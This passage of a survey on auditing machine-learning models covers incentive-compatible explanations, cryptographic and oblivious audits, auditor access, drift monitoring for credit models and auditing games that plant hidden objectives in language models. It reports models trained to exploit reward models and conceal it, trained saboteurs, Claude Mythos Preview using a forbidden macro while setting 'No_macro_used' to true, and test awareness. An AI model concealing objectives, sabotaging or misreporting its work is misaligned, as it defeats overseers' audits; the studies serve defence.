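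The two-factor example is an exception. As the last column of the table shows, reporting nothing still scores better than the truth when the auditor reserves 10 percent. By their formula, the reserved share has to exceed 25 percent. When all factors have the same influence, the formula simplifies to

threshold = (1 − Δ) / (1 − Δ + nΔ)

With three replacements per factor, the threshold is under 4 percent for an influence of 0.9, but 75 percent for an influence of 0.1. An auditor looking for weak influences therefore has to ignore the ratings most of the time or use more replacements per factor. For an influence of 0.5, going from three replacements to ten lowers the threshold to about 9 percent.

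The proof also compares truthful reporting only with reporting nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested partly false reports numerically and found that telling the truth did better than all of them when the auditor reserved at least 10 percent. But 10 percent is not always enough. In the lending example, telling the truth becomes more profitable than reporting nothing when the auditor reserves just over 4 percent, but hiding only ethnicity remains more profitable than the truth until the auditor reserves about 18 percent.

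An auditor who ignores the ratings entirely removes the incentive but uses many tests on factors that probably don't matter. A good compromise, which the proposal allows, is to give some factors a larger minimum than others. In an audit for discrimination, the auditor should always test the protected characteristics, whatever the company reports about them.

### Tests on simulated and real models

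Zhang and colleagues first calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent, using influences measured in 4,000 cases. When audits followed the ratings, the agent reported 63.1 percent of factors truthfully and rated the other 36.9 percent as 0. With a bonus for reported factors, it exaggerated 63.1 percent of them, the same share it had reported truthfully without the bonus. This suggests that these factors had no influence, and that without the bonus the agent had hidden every factor that mattered. When audits ignored the ratings, it reported everything truthfully, and reserving 10 percent of the budget made about 98 percent of its ratings truthful again. Two other scoring rules gave similar results.

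They then tested five language models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, on social-bias questions, maths problems and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The models chose from a list of possible reports, such as the truth, all zeros or all high ratings. When the list stated the expected reward for each option, the models nearly always chose to report nothing if audits followed the ratings, and to report the truth if audits ignored them. This shows little more than that the models can pick the largest number from a list. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the audit rule, they chose the truth much less often.

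The models also played repeated rounds with feedback on their scores. They hid more factors when audits followed the ratings, and the effect was clearer for the two strongest models. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. Current models don't reliably discover the best strategy by themselves, so the case for the remedy rests mainly on the mathematics and on what more capable models might do.

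A model can also understate a factor's influence when it has no incentive to do so. One question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on the maths and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered John. It rated the influence of the candidates' identities at 0, but changing them altered its answer. It gave their behaviour the highest rating, but changing that made no difference. An auditor who followed these ratings would never have tested identity, so giving every factor a minimum chance of audit also helps to catch unintentional errors.

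Because the tests change one factor at a time, a model could score perfectly even if its explanation omits two factors that are each enough to produce the answer.

### Explanations that save the auditor queries

Truthful explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Suppose a lender's model adds up weighted features and the auditor sees only whether it approves each applicant. The auditor can test whether the model uses ethnicity by changing an applicant's ethnicity, but the decision will change only if the applicant is close enough to the approval threshold. Finding such an applicant may take many queries. A truthful list of the weights would show immediately whether the model uses ethnicity.

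In *XAudit* (2022), Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri study how much explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. They find that the reduction varies greatly with the explanation method and the kinds of model the auditor has to consider. Some explanations help little in the worst case, but in their experiments every type significantly reduced the average number of queries.

These results show that explanations can help an auditor who has no access to the model itself, but not that the auditor can safely rely on them when the company has an interest in the result. *XAudit* leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations as a major direction for future research. An auditor who uses a false explanation to choose the next query may search in the wrong place.

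An auditor can look for false explanations by comparing many of them with the model's decisions, but this requires enough similar cases. For example, if a bank says that low income led to a refusal, it shouldn't approve a similar applicant with an even lower income. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) shows why the number of similar cases matters. An explanation of a single decision describes only a small region around it, and the auditor needs enough cases in that region to test it. The proof constructs two situations that differ in the quantity the auditor wants to estimate, but whose data look the same until some region contains enough cases. A refused applicant has only one case, and even an auditor may have few that are similar enough.

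### Proof that the explanation came from the model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) responds directly to Bordt and colleagues with a cryptographic protocol that prevents a company from using one model for its decisions and another for its explanations. Such a switch is hard to detect when the model is confidential.

The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which hides the model's weights but prevents the company from later claiming that it committed to different ones. When a customer submits an application, the company returns its decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify that the company computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, without learning anything else about the weights.

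The protocol uses LIME, which bases each explanation on a random sample of altered applications, so a dishonest company could try many samples and keep the most convenient explanation. To prevent this, the company commits to one random number in advance and the customer supplies another with the application. The sum of the two numbers determines the sample, so neither side controls it. The company can also commit to LIME's parameters or make them public.

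Yadav and colleagues tested the protocol on three data sets, two of them about credit. For small neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. A modified version of LIME, which first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision, gave explanations that were at least as faithful but took 4.85 minutes to prove instead of 1.17. The networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units each, so these times don't show that the method is practical for large models.

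The protocol would help in a dispute like CK's, where the company told her and the phone operator different things. If the company had used the protocol, it could not have passed off an explanation of one model as that of another.

However, a proof that the company ran LIME correctly doesn't show that LIME's explanation is faithful or stable. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the protocol can't help when the committed model is designed to produce misleading explanations. The protocol doesn't fully answer Bordt and colleagues either, because a company can still choose a convenient method and parameters before committing to them. But the company then has to use them for everyone, so a choice that hides how it treated one applicant may reveal how it treated another.

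### Checks the company can't prepare for

If the auditor tests decisions instead of explanations, the company can still give the auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that current regulatory practice requires auditors to announce audits in advance, which gives companies time to prepare.

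They suggest that auditors collect their own examples with known correct answers. For a moderation system, an auditor might collect posts that any reasonable system would allow. If the company changes its answers to appear fair, it will get more of these examples wrong, and the auditor can flag the company once its errors exceed a set tolerance.

The auditor has to keep the examples secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, provided such answers exist. Public data sets are therefore a poor basis for an audit. Even when the examples are secret, a company can hide a small amount of unfairness within the tolerance that the auditor must allow for an honest company's ordinary errors.

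Another approach is to keep the company from knowing which answers the auditor will use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this matters, citing a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' results looked better even though Meta had not introduced systematic checks of its advertisers.

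A company needs to change very few answers to pass an ordinary audit. If an auditor sends 400 applications, half from each of two groups, and the difference between the groups' approval rates is 1 percentage point above the limit, the company can pass by changing two answers. The auditor may have planted canaries, which are applications whose real answers the auditor already knows, for example because they were submitted through the normal customer channel. With five canaries, each with an 80 percent chance of going unrecognised by the company, the auditor has only a 2 percent chance of catching the change.

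Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the company answers a much larger set of applications than the auditor will read, say 2,000, and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads 400 of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the company which answers the auditor reads. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit. The protocol adds little time, since each retrieval took about a tenth of a second even from a one-gibibyte database.

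According to their formula, the company can change 220 of the 2,000 answers, or 11 percent instead of 0.5 percent, to be 95 percent sure of passing. This raises the chance of catching the company with five canaries from 2 to 37 percent. In experiments on three data sets, the protocol often roughly doubled the probability of detection, but it did badly when one group was small. On a data set of online posts where the smaller group made up 8 percent of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries.

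The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and fewer might be enough. Changing 10 of the 2,000 answers, the same 0.5 percent as before, would bring the overall difference down to the limit. The other 210 changes are a safety margin in case the auditor reads an unfavourable sample. A company willing to accept roughly an even chance of failing could skip most of them, so the protocol deters cautious companies more than reckless ones.

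Both approaches test only decisions, so they can reveal unequal treatment but not its cause. They also depend on correct answers from outside the audit. If the company recognises every canary, private retrieval alone can't show that customers get the same answers.

### Access, data and computing power

An auditor who doesn't trust a company's explanations can ask to inspect the model directly, but companies resist this to protect their trade secrets and users' data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how restricted such access can be even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved,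 and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues asked how much access an audit needs, and whether more data or computing power can substitute for access. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to perform three tasks, and varied the resources available to each probe.

- Estimating a fairness gap: the probe estimates the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups.
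- Detecting manipulation: the probe judges whether a developer has reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.
- Detecting lies: the probe judges whether a language model's reply is a lie.

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data for the first task and 1,500 for the second. The lie-detection task used four existing models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access started with the model's output alone, then expanded to include its raw scores or word probabilities, and finally its hidden layers, beginning with the one closest to the output. The researchers used the number of parameters in the probe as a proxy for computing power.

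For the fairness task, the table shows how much each resource reduced the average error of the estimate. For the other two tasks, it shows each resource's effect on AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
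| Manipulation | +0.08 from raw scores, +0.06 from the last hidden layer, almost nothing from the middle one, +0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | +0.13 from the hidden layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each further layer | +0.17 without hidden layers, +0.06 with them | At most +0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

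The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor needs only the outputs to measure it. An auditor without access to the model's internals can compensate by sending more queries. For this kind of audit, a limit on the number of queries therefore matters much more than a company's refusal to show its hidden layers.

Probes that saw only yes-or-no predictions detected manipulation no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had, because a "yes" doesn't reveal which input produced it. Access to the first hidden layer helps because that layer is closest to the input and probably retains information that later layers lose. Cryptographic proof, which the study doesn't consider, may be a substitute for this access. For small networks, a protocol like ExpProof could prove that the response came from the right input without revealing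 any hidden layers.

Probes detected lies slightly better with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts (average AUC 0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). With both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average was 0.98. But the benefit of access depended on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the probes reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

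These results come from a favourable setting, because the researchers knew the correct answers and could train their probes on them, which a real auditor often can't do. They trained the lie detectors on replies from models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lie, such as a model claiming not to know an answer when the person asking had stated a harmful intention. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds.

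For one new kind of deception, in which models gave one answer under neutral conditions and a different one under pressure, the detectors did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More access and more data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data. This is a serious problem for auditors who examine a model's internals for hidden aims, since they don't know in advance what kind of deception to look for.

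## Audits that look for hidden objectives in language models

Auditors searching for a model's hidden objective usually have no correct answer to check their findings against. Researchers supply one by planting an objective in a model, then asking auditors who haven't been told the objective to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced this kind of test, called an auditing game.

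In an audit for hidden objectives, an explanation gives the auditor a hypothesis to check against other evidence, so it doesn't have to be conclusive. A false explanation wastes time but need not lead to a false finding. An explanation method is worth using if enough of its hypotheses are true and it finds things that easier methods miss. If one hypothesis in ten is true and each takes an hour to check, the auditor makes one finding every ten hours on average. That is a good rate if no other method would have revealed the fault, but a poor one if the auditor could have found it in two hours by talking to the model.

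### The planted objective

The target of the 2025 game was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. Developers often train language models using a second model, called a reward model, which scores their answers. Marks and colleagues gave their target the hidden aim of exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the target's training.

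The first stage trained the model on text that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting what it learned about reward models, and noticing chocolate in every recipe is not enough.

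*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people played the game and three found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that could only query the model failed, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. This supports giving auditors more access, but only one team had restricted access, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data.

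### What auditors see of a model's internals

A language model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few features from a large fixed set. A person or another model labels each feature after examining the texts that activate it most strongly, and the auditor sees the labels of the features active at each token. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in the 2025 game identified the objective by inspecting such features.

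A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives the auditor sentences instead of labels. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. One turns an activation into four or five short passages of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Researchers train them together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this accuracy as the fraction of variance explained,

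FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the text is no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited some descriptions to test whether they were related to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the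 couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, so the description captured part of what drove the rhyme.

A third method uses activation oracles, which answer an auditor's questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, the oracles matched or beat the best black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

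### Automated auditors in the same game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced human auditors with a language-model agent that could chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

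The sparse autoencoder helped these agents only when the researchers had trained it on the target's data, including the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that it then worked as a complicated search engine for the incriminating text. This adds little if an auditor can search the training data directly. It may also not help with faults that arise naturally, since these may not come from documents that describe them.

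Researchers trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder on generic text and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the auditing game. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause of the audited model's behavior 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without an NLA or the training data, agents succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it and found that the NLA's output described this as a known bias of reward models.

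This is the best evidence so far that explanations of a model's internals can reveal a concealed objective, but two of the researchers' choices helped the NLA. First, they trained it at the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. They calibrated the new rules on 22 hand-graded reports and then froze them, but the measured advantage depends partly on that change.

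A simple text search also worked well in this game. Agents that could search only the text from the first training stage, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA did not improve their results. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the data from the second stage, where they expected the fault to be. NLAs did help those agents. The explanations were therefore useful when the auditor lacked the data or was searching in the wrong place.

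### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing audit tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each one by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and they used two methods of training the models not to confess. Combining these options gave 56 models.

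An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With nothing but ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools were all black-box methods in which another model wrote many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text outside the chat format (58.0 percent)
- writing the user's next message instead of the assistant's (53.2 percent)
- continuing an answer whose opening words the auditor has chosen (51.6 percent)

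Without the second model to write prompts, these methods did no better than ordinary chat.

The benefit of tools that read or alter the target model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained that model. The table shows the average effect of five such tools.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect on the agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Rises from 40.2 to 46.9 percent |
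| Demonstrations | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Stays at about 34 percent |
| Documents | Training that also penalised confessions | Falls by 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Training that also penalised confessions | Falls by 3.8 percentage points |

Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model overall, although they could help with individual behaviours. On one set of models, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it did better with other tools, finding the opposition in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

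Interpretability tools have to be compared fairly with black-box tools. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to follow known decision rules, points out that an interpretability tool may appear to help only because it elicits behaviour that better prompting would also have revealed. When the benchmark's models explained themselves truthfully, prompting did as well as or better than every method that used internals. Access to internals helped only when the method isolated the features relevant to the decision. Since an auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model's own explanations are truthful, it is sensible to start with low-effort black-box tests and then turn to internal explanations.

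The auditor's ability also affects how much an explanation adds. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer facts about a text's author, such as their native language. It did better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. But the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the same facts far more accurately from the text alone. An auditor with access to the stronger model would have had little use for the descriptions.

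### False leads

In *AuditBench*, the agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. The success rates can therefore include runs with nine wrong guesses, which a human auditor would have to investigate.

The benchmark still shows that false leads can harm an audit. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't engage in. The agent pursued these confessions instead of exploring further, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent, well below its rate with ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent failed to follow up on true leads. On a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for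 cheating.

NLAs frequently make false claims about the text the model has just read. One NLA correctly identified a passage's subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the passage didn't mention. An auditor can catch such errors by rereading the passage, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for patterns in the claims they can check. Claims about general themes are true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are true more often than those that appear once. Recurrence is therefore weak evidence that a claim is faithful.

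Additional training can reduce the number of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to check an NLA's statements during training, rewarding those it could verify and penalising those it could show to be false. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When it was done throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. An auditor who counted only false claims would prefer the vague version, even though it provides fewer leads.

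Activation oracles can also produce false leads, because they may guess a plausible answer from the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could change their oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. Oracles can also miss things, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reports nothing suspicious, the auditor should first check that it can detect the suspected fault in a model known to have it.

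### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on natural behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected surprising responses from ordinary models and ran experiments to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses because the parameter names "max" and "min" misled it. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

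They then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Opus could also use activation oracles, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, but none of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another model spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool.

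The tools influenced the answers, but the cases where they misled offset those where they helped. One reason is that the descriptions rarely mentioned causes. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output included an explicit causal claim in only 0.6 percent of cases. It typically mentioned the parameter names and the error separately, so Opus had to guess whether they were connected.

This null result seriously weakens the case for using internal explanations as evidence of why a model did something. It is weaker evidence against using them as leads, because the test gave Opus a hypothesis to judge. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has to come up with the hypothesis, and the test didn't measure whether the tools help with that. The causes in the test were also mostly in the prompt, where a capable reader could spot them, whereas nothing in a recipe request would reveal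 the fictitious Oxford study.

### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

The contrast between these results and those of the auditing games strengthens a common objection, that the games may be easier than auditing real models. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. An objective that wasn't planted might develop gradually during training and be spread more widely through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their own models may be easier to audit for this reason.

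Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection on small models of about one billion parameters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The models still varied greatly in how easily interpretability tools could detect their quirks. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, often made it harder to detect. Quirks were harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

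The objection is therefore right about many published success rates. But researchers can't calculate a success rate for natural objectives, because nobody knows which models have one. They can instead make planted objectives harder to find and check whether a tool still works. In *AuditBench*, average success across all tools fell from 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent on the hardest. Planted objectives can also be harder to find than natural faults in one respect, because researchers train the models to conceal them.

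NLAs have also helped to explain a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the data, which provided the independent confirmation that a lead needs. But the fault was visible from the start, so the case doesn't show that NLAs can find a concealed one.

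### Audits before release

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of Anthropic's pre-release audit, run by the company itself. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and gave them, along with two harmless models, to a researcher who does the same job in real audits. He had two hours and about 2,100 test conversations produced by an automated agent. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

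The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but these barely changed the averages over so many conversations. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Auditors will probably have the same problem with explanations of a model's internals, because a hidden objective may show up at only a few tokens. However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide, so the game is weak evidence of how well the audit would work on a model that had.

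Developers publish the results of such audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. While auditing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a case in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

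In the macro case, the transcript alone shows that the model used a macro and reported that it had not. The claim that it did so to deceive a grader depends on the NLA. The transcript would justify further investigation even without that claim.

Anthropic also uses NLAs to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has detected the test. NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 showed signs of this awareness on 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate rose when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it.

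These figures are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspects anything. A response counted as aware if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens suggested awareness, so choosing more tokens would have raised the rates. On a test involving blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each token, so describing every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

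### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test the method but not most of these findings. Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models, so researchers can check those NLAs' descriptions for false claims. But they can't run an NLA on Claude without its activations, which Anthropic doesn't make public. Even a purely behavioural result can be hard to reproduce. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones, because it had been told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this result appears impossible to replicate through the public interface.

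Anthropic's staff or research fellows also wrote most of the studies of these tools, including those with null results. Publishing unfavourable findings makes them more credible. A system card, like a bank's explanation, is most believable when it reports something embarrassing. If it says auditors examined a model's internals and found nothing alarming, outsiders don't know how likely the tool was to find a problem if there was one.

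A developer could make such a statement more informative by reporting how often the same tools found objectives planted in a version of the same model using several training methods. It could also report how many leads its auditors followed and how many of those leads were confirmed by other evidence. Published case studies include only the leads that seemed worth reporting, so readers can't work out what fraction of leads were false. An outside auditor with temporary access could estimate that fraction by following up every suspicious claim in a random sample of the NLA's descriptions.

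## Monitoring credit and fraud models in operation

An auditor who follows a false lead loses a few hours. A system that checks a model every day can produce false alarms every week, and people who receive too many stop investigating them. Banks and payment companies still need such systems, because customers change their habits, fraudsters try new methods and data suppliers change their formats. Engineers use the term "drift" for a change in the data a model receives.

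The most direct way to check a model in operation is to track its accuracy, but this requires the true outcomes. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, note that in fraud detection and lending, outcomes may arrive days, weeks or months after the prediction. By the time a lender sees borrowers default, it may have used the model to decide thousands of other applications.

Operators can see a model's inputs immediately, so they often compare recent inputs with earlier ones. Taly and Sato, who worked at Google, list three weaknesses of this method. It doesn't show how much a shift in a feature affects predictions. It needs different measures of distance for different kinds of feature. And when it tests one feature at a time, it misses changes in how features vary together. Attributions help with all three because they express every feature's effect in the units of the model's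 score.

Between retrainings, the model's formula is fixed. If the explanation method and its reference also stay the same, attributions can change only because the inputs have changed. Tracking attributions therefore monitors the inputs, giving the most weight to those the model uses most. For example, if a supplier stops sending income data for half of a lender's applicants and the lender's software fills the gaps with the average income, income will barely affect those applicants' scores. The average attribution for income will fall the same day, long before any extra defaults appear.

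Google had a similar case in October 2019, on a model that recommended content to billions of users. An engineer received an alert that one feature had lost importance, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. The feature came from another team, whose infrastructure migration had left it missing for many cases. After the engineer retrained the model, two other features made up for the missing one and quality recovered. The case shows that an attribution alarm can work on a very large service, but not that attributions were necessary, since a count of missing values would probably have revealed the same fault.

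### From baseline to alarm

To set the baseline for an attribution alarm, the operator explains a large set of cases, usually the training data, and averages the size of each feature's attribution. The system repeats this for a recent window of live cases and compares the two sets of averages. If the difference passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and someone has to investigate the cause.

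AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* and Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describe two commercial versions of this procedure.

| Step | Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Training data | Training data or earlier live data |
| Live window | Depends on the operator's schedule | 24 hours by default, 1 hour at the shortest |
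| Comparison | One score for the ranking of all features | A separate comparison for each feature |
| Threshold | Alarm if the score is below 0.90 | One threshold per feature |

Google's documentation gives a default threshold of 0.3, but defines it as a distance between input distributions, so an operator should choose thresholds for attributions rather than rely on the default. Taly and Sato compare average absolute attributions. This gives a difference in units of the model's score, but absolute values hide a change of sign. If a feature that used to lower most applicants' risk scores now raises them by the same amount, the average stays the same, even though the feature can now be a reason for refusal.

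Amazon's alarm doesn't show which feature moved because its score covers all features together, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis* describes the separate values that Clarify publishes for each feature, which an investigator can use to find the one that moved. Google Cloud's list of common causes includes new data sources, changes in how a company logs its data, seasonal changes in customers and updates to another model that supplies a feature. The investigator can narrow the search by comparing attributions with inputs.

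| Inputs, tested one at a time | Attributions | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Missing values, data sources and the mix of customers |
| Steady | Changed | Whether features now vary together differently, or someone has updated the model |
| Changed | Steady | Whether the changed feature matters to outcomes even though the model ignores it |
| Steady | Steady | True outcomes, once they arrive |

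The investigator can then repair the data, retrain the model, or accept the change and set a new baseline. A new baseline stops the alarm even if nobody has found the cause, so the operator should record why the change was acceptable.

Amazon closed its version to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS advises others to run the open-source SHAP library on a schedule and set up their own alerts. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* lists seven ready-made replacements for the wider monitoring service. None is described as focusing on attributions, so a bank that wants them will have to build part of the monitoring itself. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes two versions of Google's service. Google recommends the older one for models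 that need production-level support. The newer one, which also tracks attributions, is still in preview.

### What a ranking score misses

Amazon's score is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, a measure of how well one ranking preserves another. To calculate it, one ranks the features by their live attributions but gives each its baseline attribution, a. Features lower in the ranking count for less:

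DCG = a₁/log₂(2) + a₂/log₂(3) + a₃/log₂(4) + …

Here a₁ is the baseline attribution of the feature ranked first in the live data, a₂ that of the second-ranked feature, and so on. Dividing the result by its value for the original ranking gives the nDCG, which is 1 if the order hasn't changed.

Suppose features A, B, C and D have baseline attributions of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The original ranking gives 0.40 + 0.30/1.585 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/2.322, or 0.732. If A and B swap places, the sum is 0.695, and the score is 0.695/0.732, or 0.95.

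| Order in the live data | nDCG | Alarm below 0.90? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | No |
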